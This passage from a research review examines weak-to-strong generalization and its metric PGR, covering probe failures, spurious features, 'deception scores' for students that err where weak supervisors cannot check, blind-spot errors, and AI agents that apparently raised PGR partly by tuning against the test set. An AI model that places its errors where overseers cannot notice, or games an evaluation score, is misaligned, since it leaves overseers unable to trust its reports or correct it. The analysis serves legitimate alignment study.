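The researchers also tested 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at successive points in pretraining. They used preference tasks on helpfulness and harmlessness, with a 1B model from each family as supervisor. Students built on the earliest checkpoints failed to beat their supervisors. Those built on later checkpoints succeeded, and their accuracy then levelled off. How well a linear probe could read the concept from a checkpoint predicted the student's success better than pretraining loss did, with an R² of about 0.90 for Pythia on harmlessness.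 Some of this correlation is expected, because the students were themselves linear classifiers on a frozen model. Still, each family's supervisor stayed the same, so the change from failure to success must have come from pretraining.

In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) assume that the strong model starts with less information. In their setup, a reward is the sum of several parts, one for each task, and each part depends on its own direction. The strong model is a two-layer network with a group of neurons for each task. For each task, it starts with a small region of the space that contains the direction, but not with the direction itself. The weak model is a smaller network that has learned one task almost correctly. The strong model produces inputs that lie mostly in that task's region, the weak model scores them, and the strong model trains on a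 transformed version of the scores.

Awano and Suzuki prove that a constant share of the relevant neurons line up with the correct direction. The training time depends on the size of the region, not on the much larger space around it. The other tasks' neurons keep their directions if those tasks have more neurons than the target task or count for less in the reward. In a simulation with 1,024 dimensions and a region of 128, the target neurons' alignment reached about 0.95 in 10,000 steps, while the alignment of the other task's neurons stayed at about 1.

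They also prove that standard fine-tuning can make the model forget related tasks. This doesn't show that weak labels are better than gold ones, because much of the difference comes from where the inputs lie. The fine-tuned model gets correct labels, apart from random noise, but its inputs are drawn from the whole space. The proofs cover only the first layer of the network and require the target function to be symmetric around zero.

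The theorem doesn't imply a positive PGR, because the student's guaranteed error on the target task is never smaller than the weak model's. Awano and Suzuki count the student as stronger because it learns the task while keeping its other abilities, which the weak model never had. PGR doesn't measure those abilities.

The two papers also differ on what the supervisor provides. For Yao and colleagues, the supervisor picks one end of a direction the model has already found, then makes that direction more accurate. In the other paper, it picks out one direction among 128 or more dimensions, which is closer to teaching. Awano and Suzuki call this eliciting latent knowledge, which is fair if knowing roughly where a concept lies counts as knowing it.

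### Is choosing the concept alignment?

If elicitation works mainly because the right concepts are already salient to the model, the supervisor mainly chooses which of them to use, and that takes little information. Suppose a model has 1,000 equally likely concepts, which give unrelated answers to a set of yes/no questions. Picking one takes about 10 bits. A label that is right 70% of the time, with random errors, provides about 0.12 bits, so a supervisor would need at least 84 labels. Teaching a model to understand computer code would take far more. This may be why a supervisor who does badly at a task can still get a strong model to do it well.

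One view is that choosing which concept to use is itself alignment. Suppose a model can already judge replies by their charm, length or honesty, and its developers want honesty. If it judges by honesty, it is following their intent, even if they taught it nothing about honesty. On this view, a high PGR can come from elicitation and still reflect alignment, because alignment consists of directing an ability at the right target.

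Wen and colleagues describe a similar division of labour. People would write the principles for an assistant, and ICM would label which replies follow them better. People would also have to check that the model interprets the principles as intended. This check matters because the labels depend on the concept the model attaches to the words, which may not be what the writers meant.

I think this view is right about what alignment requires on a judging task, but PGR is still not a good measure of it. If the intended concept is the only one salient to the model, the model will settle on it whether or not it follows the supervisor. TruthfulQA and GSM8K are close to that case, since the model settled on the intended concept with no labels.

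A fairer test would use the same questions with different intended concepts. One supervisor could label pairs of poems by whether they mention the sun, and another could label the same pairs by how well they are written, with each concept having its own gold labels. If the two sets of gold labels often disagreed, a student that ignored its supervisor could score well on at most one of them, so a model that scored well on both would have to be following its supervisors' labels and not just its own idea of a good poem. Most tasks in PGR experiments don't allow this comparison, because they have only one set of gold labels and the intended concept is usually also the easiest one to find.

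## Tests in which the easiest concept is not the intended one

Models find the intended concept in GSM8K and TruthfulQA without any labels, so testing whether a student learned from its supervisor requires data in which another concept is easier to learn. Several groups have built such data since 2023, mostly to test unsupervised methods and reward models.

### A truth probe that learned the wrong feature

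The first of these tests concerned CCS, or contrast-consistent search, which Burns and other colleagues had developed before the OpenAI paper. CCS turns each question into two texts, one ending in "yes" and the other in "no", and trains a linear probe on the model's activations for both. If the probe gives the "yes" text a probability of p and the "no" text a probability of q, its loss on that question is:

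loss = (p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add to 1, as they should for a claim and its negation. The second rewards confidence, because a probe that answered 0.5 to everything would be consistent but useless. The method's developers hoped few things in a language model besides knowledge of the truth would fit this pattern.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can minimize the loss by tracking any yes/no property of the questions. For example, a probe has a loss of zero if it outputs 1 for the "yes" version and 0 for the "no" version of every question with an odd number of letters, and the reverse for the rest. Which property the probe learns therefore depends on other things, such as which one is most prominent in the activations.

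They then tried this on film reviews with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, and scored every probe on both the sentiment of the review and the extra word. Accuracy on sentiment fell to 50% for CCS and two other unsupervised methods. Many of the CCS probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the extra word. Much the same happened when the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion attributed to Alice, an expert on film reviews.

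In a subtler version, the examples in the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes then gave wrong answers on new texts about companies but stayed accurate on other topics. The other two methods mostly kept their accuracy.

Farquhar and colleagues caution that they don't know whether the probes represent Alice's opinion. In the film reviews, a probe might only register whether her word matches the one at the end of the prompt. But a probe trained on correct labels worked well in all their experiments, so the activations still contained the right answer, and correct labels were enough to single it out. A weak supervisor would have to single it out with labels that are partly wrong.

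### Three challenges for unsupervised elicitation

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wider range of methods on more realistic data. They argue that the usual benchmarks are too easy in three ways. Nothing in the data is more salient than the truth, right and wrong answers are equally common, and every item has a definite answer. They built datasets that lack each of these properties and ran them on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They tested several kinds of method:

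- Prompting with no examples, or with examples that the model has labelled itself over several rounds. Earlier work had found this second method about as accurate as internal coherence maximization and much cheaper.
- Probes trained without labels, using CCS or principal component analysis (PCA).
- An easy-to-hard probe, trained on correct labels for simple "larger than" statements.
- Combinations of these. One probe used both the CCS loss and the easy labels, and ensembles pooled 128 or 256 probes.

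An unsupervised probe separates items into two groups but doesn't identify which group is "true". The researchers chose whichever assignment scored better against the gold labels, which developers would not have on a superhuman task.

**Salient features other than truth.** The first dataset used GSM8K problems, each with one right and one wrong solution. The researchers added a line saying that a professor had given a certain answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When the researchers instead changed the punctuation of one solution, the accuracy of most methods changed by at most 5 points. When they changed its tense, the accuracy of most methods changed by at most 2 points.

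The researchers attribute the difference to salience. Another possible reason is that a professor's opinion is normally good evidence, and without labels the model could not learn that this professor was right only half the time. That reason doesn't apply to the banana test, though, and two other datasets are also harder to explain this way.

LIAR contains political statements with separate, uncorrelated labels for whether each is factually correct and whether it leans left or right. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's output matched the political labels better than the factual ones. When it asked about factual correctness, every method except the PCA ensembles still matched the political labels better. Results were similar on Civil Comments, a set of comments from a news site. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except prompting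 with self-labelled examples matched the toxicity labels about as well as the labels for sexually explicit content, or better.

**Unbalanced training sets.** Someone who wants to catch malicious code will mostly have examples of harmless code. To test this, the researchers used sequences of ten computer commands from an earlier experiment, in which GPT-4o mini had either done a task honestly or secretly downloaded and run a dummy malware file. They trained on sets in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe.

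With 99% or 100% safe examples, only the easy-to-hard probe had a ROC AUC above 0.75, reaching 0.87 on the larger model. That probe never trains on the commands, so the share of safe examples can't affect it. On the smaller model it scored only 0.67, although CCS could reach 0.75 with balanced data. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* also reports that a weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. A probe could therefore have done fairly well by recognising that model's style.

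Imbalance did not always hurt performance. On GSM8K, the CCS and PCA probes did much worse when every training solution was right but, to the researchers' surprise, did as well or better when every solution was wrong.

**Questions without an answer.** The last dataset mixed GSM8K solutions with political claims that are matters of value, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, wrong solutions low scores, and political claims scores in between. The researchers measured this with:

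relative confidence = ½ × variance of the maths scores ÷ variance of all the scores

The measure is 50% when the maths and political scores have the same distribution. If both had the same average but the political scores had a tenth of the variance, it would be 91%. Every method was below 60% on this measure, even though some had a ROC AUC above 0.8 on the maths. Prompting with self-labelled examples classified all the politically liberal answers as correct. Some of the unsupervised probes learned to tell maths from politics.

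Canavan and colleagues conclude that no technique reliably does well on all three challenges. Ensembles and combinations sometimes helped, but a method that avoided the easier, unintended concept in one dataset usually learned it in another.

The experiments didn't include fine-tuning or any weak-to-strong method, so the results are only indirect evidence about PGR. A student trained on weak labels might have avoided the professor's answers, because weak labels carry information about the intended concept that the tested methods lacked. The confidence loss is more worrying, because it would reinforce the student's own predictions even if those matched the professor's answers.

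### Elicitation as a measure of alignment

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, had already proposed a score for this kind of situation. They trained reward models on one kind of instruction and tested them on another, choosing the pairs so that the intended concept, "this response follows the instruction", would sometimes conflict with other concepts. They call their score elicitation and define it as the share of examples a model classifies correctly out of those it is capable of classifying correctly:

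elicitation = accuracy after training on the original data ÷ capability on the new data

They describe elicitation as an absolute measure of a model's alignment on a set of instructions. This fits Leike's definition, under which a model is aligned if it uses all of its ability to follow instructions.

To estimate capability, they fine-tuned the model on up to 650 examples of the new data, tried seven training methods and took the best result. If the new data contained a cue that gave away the answers, they used a version without it. They note that the estimate is imperfect, because fine-tuning might teach the model new skills and can't show whether the model has any general idea of following instructions.

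A second score, differential elicitation, subtracts the accuracy of an untrained model before dividing by capability. For the student in the earlier example, with 70% accuracy, a supervisor at 60%, a ceiling of 80% and a zero-shot score of 68%, the three scores would be:

- PGR: (70 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60) = 0.5
- Elicitation: 70 ÷ 80 = 0.875
- Differential elicitation: (70 − 68) ÷ 80 = 0.025

A model that guesses on two-choice questions gets an elicitation of at least 50%, so these scores look better than they are.

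The reward models did very well on most of the 69 changes of data. For example, after training on Python problems, LLaMA-30B had an elicitation of 87% on questions about US history. This could mean that the model had learned to judge whether responses follow instructions, and an ordinary benchmark would have given no reason to doubt that explanation.

The tests designed to separate concepts gave different results. When an instruction mentioned a $100 reward for disobeying it, the reward model preferred blatantly disobedient responses. When an instruction asked for a wrong answer, the model preferred the right one. It also favoured responses that repeated common human misconceptions. Clymer and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to prefer responses that sound like a certain kind of person found in internet text.

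They compared LLaMA-30B, trained as a reward model, with a rule that picks whichever response the untrained model finds more predictable. The reward model agreed with this rule on 70% of the test examples and with the correct answer on 66%. The researchers first suspected that predictability had been a useful shortcut in the training data, but how well the shortcut worked there correlated only weakly (0.2) with whether the model later made the same mistakes as the rule. They suggest instead that features common in pretraining text are more salient, though they call the evidence for this weak. Larger models did no better on the tests that separated concepts, and their mistakes overlapped more with the rule's.

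Which training method looked best also depended on the test. When the researchers trained and tested on the same kind of data, a standard fine-tuning method called LoRA got 94% right. Mass Mean Shift, which uses the difference between the model's average activations for good and bad responses, got 86%. On the 15 hardest changes between training and test data, Mass Mean Shift did better, with a differential elicitation of 12% compared with 4% for LoRA, out of a possible 48%. But even Mass Mean Shift was near chance or worse on 6 of the 15.

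I don't think it is wrong to call elicitation "alignment", but the term holds only for the data on which it is measured. The 87% on history questions is consistent with either a model that follows instructions or one that prefers plausible internet text, because both choose the same responses there. These experiments also trained on correct labels, and weak labels would make the intended concept harder to identify.

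### When the weak labels contain a shortcut

In a weak-to-strong experiment, the easier concept can come from the supervisor's training data as well as the student's. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studied datasets in which a feature such as a photo's background usually matches the label. In Waterbirds, the background matches the type of bird in 95% of the original training photos.

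Suppose a student classifies birds only by the background of the photo. Its supervisor classifies 80% of the birds correctly on any background, and the ceiling model 98%. On a test with the original mix of photos, the student scores 95%, so its PGR is 0.83. On a test in which half the backgrounds are misleading, the same student scores 50%, so its PGR is −1.67.

Liu and colleagues proved when students should gain in a simplified regression model. Let *s* be the share of atypical examples in the supervisor's labelled data, *u* the share in the student's unlabelled data, and *t* the share in the test. If the student has plenty of weak labels and represents the groups very differently from its supervisor, the errors are proportional to:

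- Supervisor: d + (t − s)² × M
- Student: 1 + (u − s)² × M

Here d is at least 2 and grows with the number of features the supervisor uses to represent the groups, and M measures how far apart the groups are. When *u* equals *s*, the student always does better than its supervisor. But if *s* is 0.4, *u* is 0.1 and *t* is 0.5, the supervisor's error is d + 0.01M and the student's is 1 + 0.09M, so the student does worse whenever M is more than 12.5 × (d − 1). The supervisor's predictions are least reliable far from the mix of examples it learned from, and the student inherits that error.

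Experiments with pretrained image models on four datasets followed the same pattern. If the supervisor had learned from skewed data, students gained accuracy when their own data were equally skewed, and gained less as their data became more balanced. A developer who collected balanced data for the student could therefore get a worse result.

Liu and colleagues retrained each student on the examples it was most confident about, using a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels. Average accuracy rose for 67 of 70 combinations of models and data. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose by 21% in relative terms. When the supervisor was skewed, though, part of the improvement came from discarding atypical examples, which made the student's data more like the supervisor's.

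The student can also perform poorly when its data are simply unfamiliar to the supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* used supervisors trained on ordinary photographs to label corrupted ones. For 11 of the 19 kinds of corruption, the student did worse than its supervisor, so PGR was negative.

The word "intent" is awkward to apply to their preference experiment. The supervisor learned from people's judgements of which reply was more helpful, then labelled pairs of replies for a student. The student was scored against gold labels for which reply was more harmless. When the two criteria conflicted, a student would score higher by ignoring its supervisor and choosing the more harmless reply than by faithfully choosing the more helpful one. A high PGR may therefore mean that the student departed from what its supervisor had learned.

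RAVEN, the method proposed in that work, trains a student on several supervisors and learns a weight for each. It starts with items they all label the same way, then adjusts the weights and the student together so that the student's predictions and the combined labels fit each other. The most accurate supervisor usually ended up with the most weight, although RAVEN uses no gold labels to compare them. The method can only give more weight to supervisors whose labels fit what the student already represents. This works when the student already tends to predict the correct concept, but could make results worse when it tends to predict the background.

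### The same student under two intents

The choice of gold labels alone can decide whether PGR is positive or negative. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an example with three independent coin tosses, u, v and z, each worth +1 or −1. The supervisor predicts 2u + z + v. The student can represent u and z but not v, so it learns 2u + z. The truth might be ½u + v or its negative, −½u − v. The table shows the average squared errors and the resulting PGR.

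| Truth | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Ceiling's error | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½u + v | 3.25 | 4.25 | 1 | −0.44 |
| −½u − v | 11.25 | 8.25 | 1 | 0.29 |

The inputs, the weak labels and the trained student are identical in both rows. Li and Cai prove that a developer cannot determine which row applies from any amount of unlabelled data, but can with clean labels. Their proofs cover only students that respond linearly to their labels, not ordinary fine-tuning of a whole language model. But the example shows that a single PGR depends as much on how well the gold labels match the student's leanings as on how the student responded to supervision.

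### What a better test needs

Researchers could turn the poem test, in which two supervisors label the same items by different concepts, into a score. One supervisor might label comments by whether they are toxic and the other by whether they are sexually explicit. The researchers would train one student on each supervisor's labels and test both students on comments that fit only one of the two concepts. They would score each student against gold labels for its own supervisor's concept and average the two scores.

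A student that ignores its supervisor gives the same answers under both intents, and each answer is right for only one of them, so its average is always 50%. Suppose that both supervisors are right 70% of the time on these items, and that ceilings trained on gold labels are right 95% of the time:

| Student | Toxicity | Explicitness | Average | PGR, toxicity only | PGR, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
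| Always judges toxicity | 95% | 5% | 50% | 1.0 | −0.8 |
| Copies its supervisor | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| Follows each intent | 90% | 80% | 85% | 0.8 | 0.6 |

An experiment on toxicity alone would rank the first student highest, although it learned nothing from its supervisor. Researchers can keep the PGR formula if they apply it to pairs of intents and test on the items where those intents conflict.

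The two intents should agree on most of the training data, because people supervising a superhuman model could label only the easy cases, where many concepts give the same answer. But the intents must differ on some of the data. If both supervisors gave the same labels for the same prompts, the two students would be identical, so their average would have to be 50% and the experiment would show only the student's default.

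The students therefore need some evidence of which intent applies. This could be an instruction, as in the LIAR and Civil Comments prompts, or a small share of training items on which the intents differ. With 4,000 Waterbirds photos, for example, a supervisor who cares about the bird and one who cares about the background would disagree on about 200. If each labelled 70% of those correctly, about 140 labels would match its own intent and 60 would match the other, which is strong evidence for any student that can use it.

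At least one concept in each pair should also be less salient than the other. If both were equally easy, a good score would show only that the student can switch between two easy concepts. The ceilings are needed here too, because a student that fails on the less salient concept might be unable to represent it. If the same model can learn to judge sexual explicitness from gold labels, the student's failure comes from its supervision.

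How natural a concept seems to people is a poor guide to whether a model will find it first in a given dataset. On LIAR, the intended concept was truth, but nearly every method matched political leaning instead. This weakens a possible defense of ordinary PGR, that developers will mostly want natural concepts such as truth, which a model is likely to find by default.

Passing the test would rule out the simpler explanation that the student did what it would have done anyway, though it would not establish the student's motives. Researchers could run the test on LIAR and Civil Comments, which already contain gold labels for both intents, by training a weak supervisor for each intent and a student for each supervisor.

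## Students whose objectives conflict with the supervisor's

A student that has learned the intended concept could still apply it selectively, following its supervisor's wishes on questions the supervisor can judge and departing from them on the rest. PGR depends on how many answers are right, not which ones, so it can't reveal this pattern.

### Two students with the same PGR

Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 requests to a chatbot as safe or unsafe. It understands 600 of them and labels 570 of those correctly. The other 400 involve chemistry that it doesn't understand, so it guesses and gets 200 right.

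| Model | Right on the 600 ordinary requests | Right on the 400 chemistry requests | Total | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 570 | 200 | 770 | 0 |
| Student A | 516 | 344 | 860 | 0.5 |
| Student B | 600 | 260 | 860 | 0.5 |
| Ceiling | 600 | 350 | 950 | 1 |

Student A makes mistakes at the same rate on both kinds of request, while Student B makes all of its mistakes on chemistry. If the supervisor checked their work on the ordinary requests, it would find most of A's 84 mistakes and none from B, so it would probably choose B. But on chemistry, where the supervisor can't recognise mistakes, B makes 140 and A makes only 56.

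The ceiling, the same model as B but trained on correct labels, also makes mistakes only on chemistry, so that pattern isn't suspicious in itself. But B gets 90 fewer chemistry requests right than the ceiling.

### Giving the student a second objective

OpenAI's plan assumed that base models have no long-term goals of their own. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when training gives the student a goal that conflicts with its supervisor's. The supervisors were mostly GPT-2 models from 2019, so the results are an early demonstration rather than a measurement of current systems.

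The supervisor's goal was harmlessness. Given a prompt and two replies, a model had to prefer the less harmful one. In the reward-modelling experiments, the researchers trained each student in three ways:

- No conflict: the student trains only on the supervisor's probabilities.
- Explicit conflict: whenever the student prefers the harmful reply, an extra term in the loss pushes it further in that direction.
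- Implicit conflict: the student also trains on 4,000 correctly labelled examples of helpfulness. The two goals conflict because a helpful answer to a dangerous question is often a harmful one.

The researchers then counted a model as "knowing" an item if, after training on gold labels, it gave the correct answer a probability of at least 0.75. This divided the test items into four groups: those known only by the supervisor, only by the strong model, by both, or by neither.

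A second objective will usually cost the student some accuracy on the first. Yang and colleagues argue that the student should lose the items that neither model knows first, and the items that only the strong model knows last. Those last items are the main benefit of weak-to-strong training, and the supervisor can't see mistakes on them. The deception score measures how much of the loss falls there:

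deception score = lost items that only the strong model knows ÷ all lost items

A lost item is one that the student gets right when trained without conflict and wrong when trained with it. If the second objective makes a student lose 200 items, 80 of which only the strong model can answer, the score is 0.4.

In reward modelling, deception scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5, especially with the smallest GPT-2 as supervisor. Scores rose as the student became more capable and fell as the supervisor became more capable. Most students still beat their supervisors on harmlessness, in some cases even with the conflicting objective, so a positive PGR can coexist with a high deception score.

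The pattern also appeared with SimPO and DPO, two methods that train a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. With both methods, the student's training data included only which reply the supervisor preferred, without a probability. Capability seemed to matter more than size, since results differed between Llama 3 8B and the newer Llama 3.1 8B, which are the same size.

Yang and colleagues tried several remedies. Bootstrapping through an intermediate model lowered the scores somewhat. Giving less weight to labels the supervisor was unsure of had little effect, and so did training only on correct labels that the supervisor was confident in.

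### How much of the pattern comes from the set-up

Yang and colleagues treat any positive deception score as a sign of deception, but random losses would also produce a positive score. If 30% of the items a student could lose are known only to the strong model, random losses would give a score of about 0.3. The researchers partly address this by showing that, with the largest GPT-2 as supervisor, the score rose faster than this share did as students became more capable. They conclude that stronger models are probably more prone to deceive.

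The explicit conflict, though, makes mistakes more likely where the supervisor is unsure. Let w be the probability the supervisor assigns to the harmless reply on a training item. While the student prefers the harmful reply, the extra term has a weight of 0.5, and the two terms together pull the student's probability for the harmless reply towards w ÷ 1.5.

- If w is 0.9, the student moves towards 0.6. Once it passes 0.5 the extra term switches off, and the student continues to 0.9.
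- If w is 0.6, the student moves towards 0.4 and stays on the wrong side.

The dividing line is w = 0.75, which happens to be the researchers' threshold for counting an item as known to the supervisor. A student that starts out wrong therefore tends to stay wrong on exactly the items that don't meet that threshold, whatever its own abilities.

This can't explain everything, because the same pattern appeared in the implicit conflict, which has no such term. But a similar mechanism is plausible there. When the supervisor's labels are weak or often wrong, they may do little to stop the helpfulness examples from changing the student's answer.

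### Blind spots in four training pipelines

*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) looked for a related pattern without adding a conflicting objective. Llama 3.2 3B supervised Llama 3.1 8B on two datasets of human preferences about safety, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Each dataset provided 5,000 pairs to train the supervisor, 5,000 for it to label and 5,000 for testing.

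They trained the supervisor either by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the replies people preferred or by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They trained the student either by SFT on the replies its supervisor preferred or by reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which the reward model learns from the supervisor's preferences. Combining these gives four pipelines.

A model's confidence in a reply depends on the probability it assigns to the text, compared with the other reply. The researchers count an error as a blind-spot error if the student is confidently wrong where its supervisor is unsure, meaning that the student's confidence in the correct reply is below 0.25 and the supervisor's is between 0.25 and 0.75. The blind-spot score is the share of the student's errors that are blind-spot errors.

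| Data | Supervisor → student | Student's errors out of 5,000 | Student's variance | Blind-spot score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | SFT → SFT | 2,494 | 0.014 | 0.002 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | SFT → RLAIF | 2,513 | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RLHF → SFT | 2,498 | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RLHF → RLAIF | 2,339 | 0.088 | 0.457 |
| HH-RLHF | SFT → SFT | 2,491 | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| HH-RLHF | SFT → RLAIF | 2,802 | 0.041 | 0.162 |
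| HH-RLHF | RLHF → SFT | 2,500 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| HH-RLHF | RLHF → RLAIF | 2,722 | 0.050 | 0.073 |

The first and fourth rows are a real counterpart to Students A and B. The RLHF → RLAIF student made slightly fewer errors than the SFT → SFT student, but about 1,070 of its errors were blind-spot errors, compared with 5 for the SFT → SFT student. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have preferred the RLHF → RLAIF student.

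However, all eight students were right on only 44% to 53% of the test pairs, and guessing would give 50%. The experiment therefore shows that errors can fall in very different places, but it does not show what happens when weak-to-strong training succeeds.

The researchers also looked for a warning sign. Building on misfit theory, they derived an upper limit on the student's error and split this limit into bias, variance and covariance components. Bias is a consistent difference between two models' average confidence, variance is how widely one model's confidence is spread, and covariance is how much two models' confidence rises and falls together.

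The student's variance predicted blind-spot errors best, with a rank correlation of 0.929 across the eight settings. The upper limit as a whole came next at 0.833. The correlation for the covariance between student and supervisor was 0.595, which was not statistically significant. Without the most extreme setting, the correlation for variance was still 0.893.

Part of this correlation follows from the definition. A student whose confidence always stays between 0.25 and 0.75 can't make a blind-spot error, so low variance nearly guarantees a low score. Some of the supporting figures also look wrong. On PKU-SafeRLHF, one table lists a standard deviation in confidence of 0.117 for the RLHF → RLAIF student and 0.291 for the SFT → SFT student. The first value is too small for a student with over a thousand confidence scores below 0.25, so the two values may be swapped.

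Variance doesn't explain the results on HH-RLHF either, because the student with the highest variance didn't make the most blind-spot errors. Osooli and colleagues suggest that the supervisor's training also matters, because it determines where the supervisor is unsure. A broader version of the score also counts cases in which both the student and the supervisor were confidently wrong. For the RLHF → RLAIF student on HH-RLHF, the original score is 0.073 and the broader one is 0.300, so the supervisor shared most of the errors that the broader score counts.

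### Does the pattern show deception?

Yang and colleagues write that strong students "intentionally" produce misaligned behaviour where their supervisors lack knowledge. The natural objection is that their score measures only where students make mistakes. A student can make more mistakes on chemistry because its chemistry labels were bad, without planning to exploit its supervisor's ignorance.

One of their own cases supports the objection. A user asks how to steal electricity, and the harmless reply suggests legal ways to find affordable energy. The supervisor, a GPT-2 model, gave that reply a probability of 0.43. Mistral 7B gave it 0.99 after training on gold labels, so the researchers count the item as part of the strong model's knowledge. But the Mistral student trained on weak labels without conflict gave it only 0.53, and adding the helpfulness examples lowered this to 0.30.

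The "knowledge" here belongs to a copy of the model trained on gold labels. The student itself was nearly undecided, and a modest push changed its answer. Incomplete elicitation describes this at least as well as deception does.

Training students only on correct, confident labels did not fix the problem, but that is not strong evidence of deception either. Removing the uncertain items also removes the harmlessness training on them, so the helpfulness examples are left to shape the student's answers to such items. This could explain the failure as well as Yang and colleagues' suggestion that students may infer what their supervisor doesn't know from which kinds of item are missing.

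The researchers acknowledge a similar ambiguity in another test. They compared students trained without any conflict to the same models trained on gold labels, and again found many mistakes on items that only the strong model knew. They couldn't tell whether active deception or wrong labels caused these mistakes. Osooli and colleagues, who also use the word "deception", say that their score identifies areas of high risk but doesn't definitively prove strategic intent.

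To show a motive, an experiment would have to keep the labels the same and change only the oversight. For example, researchers could tell a model that a person will check some answers and not others, then ask it the same questions under both conditions. If the model did worse when it expected no one to check, poor labels could not explain the difference.

The existing tests still show that a student can be better than its supervisor overall yet confidently wrong where the supervisor cannot notice, and that its accuracy on questions the supervisor can judge does not reveal these errors. This matters for oversight whether or not the model intends the errors, because a wrong answer about a dangerous chemical does the same harm either way. Yang and colleagues' results also suggest that the problem grows with the gap between student and supervisor, which would be wide in the situation that weak-to-strong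 experiments are meant to represent.

### Whether fairness, robustness and privacy pass to the student

A student can also lose something its supervisor has without any conflict between their objectives, because the labels may not carry it. Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Trust*, tested this with Pythia models, using one with 14 million parameters to supervise one with 410 million. They measured four properties:

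- Fairness: on census data, whether the model predicts an income above $50,000 equally often for men and women.
- Robustness to unfamiliar text: accuracy at judging sentiment when sentences are rewritten in another style, such as Shakespearean English.
- Robustness to attack: accuracy on text that someone has altered to mislead the model.
- Privacy: how little of the Enron company's emails an attacker can extract from a model trained on them.

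The researchers added a training term or procedure that favours the property to neither model's training, to the supervisor's only, or to both. They count a property as passing from weak to strong if the student has more of it than the supervisor and the ceiling has more of it than the student. That means the property's PGR must be between 0 and 1.

| Which models' training favours the property | Fairness | Unfamiliar text | Attack | Privacy |
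|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Supervisor only | No | Yes | No | No |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The setup in the middle row most closely resembles a human who has the right values but can pass them on only through labels. Only robustness to unfamiliar text met the standard there, with the student scoring 75% and the supervisor 72%. The students became fairer and more resistant to attack than before, but they did not surpass their supervisors on these properties. In the last row, the researchers also trained the student directly for the property, so its successes there don't show that the labels conveyed the goal.

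The student was less private than its supervisor every time. Protecting the supervisor lowered the share of text that an attacker could extract from 18% to 14% for the supervisor, but only from 45% to 44% for the student. The student had trained on different emails without protection, and the supervisor's labels could not stop it from memorising them. Protecting the student as well lowered its share to 26%. Larger models tend to memorise more, so the ceiling was no more private than the supervisor, and there was no gap for PGR to measure.

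A supervisor's wish for fairness can conflict with the gold labels. In the census data, men were more likely than women to earn over $50,000, so a student that matched the gold labels perfectly would have the highest possible PGR for accuracy but would be unfair by the researchers' measure. Their fairness training reduced the difference between men and women by up to 3 percentage points, or 60%, and lowered accuracy by no more than 1.5 points. PGR based on accuracy would be slightly lower for the fairer student, so a developer who wanted equal treatment would have to measure it separately.

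## AI agents that optimised the score: Anthropic's 2026 experiment

A score's omissions matter more when someone is trying to raise it. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents spent 800 hours trying to raise PGR and got it to 0.97. Burns and colleagues had described OpenAI's plan, in which weak-to-strong training would help align the first AI system able to do alignment research. In Anthropic's experiment, AI agents were already doing research, on weak-to-strong training itself. Some of their methods raised PGR without using the supervisor's labels or the student's knowledge.

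### From 0.23 to 0.97

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. They built three yes/no tasks: choosing the better of two chat replies, checking solutions to maths problems, and checking computer code. Each task had one test similar to the training data and one less similar. For chat, the training data and first test came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and the second test from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. For code, the second test used harder programming problems.

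Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four known methods: training on all the weak labels, training on the most confident ones, unsupervised elicitation, and training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor. Their best PGR on chat was 0.23. They then gave the task to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each in its own sandbox with all the gold labels removed. The agents shared findings on a forum and sent predictions to a server, which returned a PGR. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

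Each agent began with a different vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas but still reached almost three times the human score.

The comparison with the two researchers is not quite even, because the server accepted unlimited submissions. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned their test set into a validation set, which is data used to tune a method. One of the agents' simplest methods also raises doubts about the human baseline. It trains the student for two passes on the half of the data where the supervisor is most confident, then for three passes on all the data at half the learning rate. Its PGR was 0.68, although it closely resembles a method the researchers had tuned by hand. Either the order of training matters a great deal, or much of the gain came from tuning against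 the test set.

### A consistency probe and random changes to the weights

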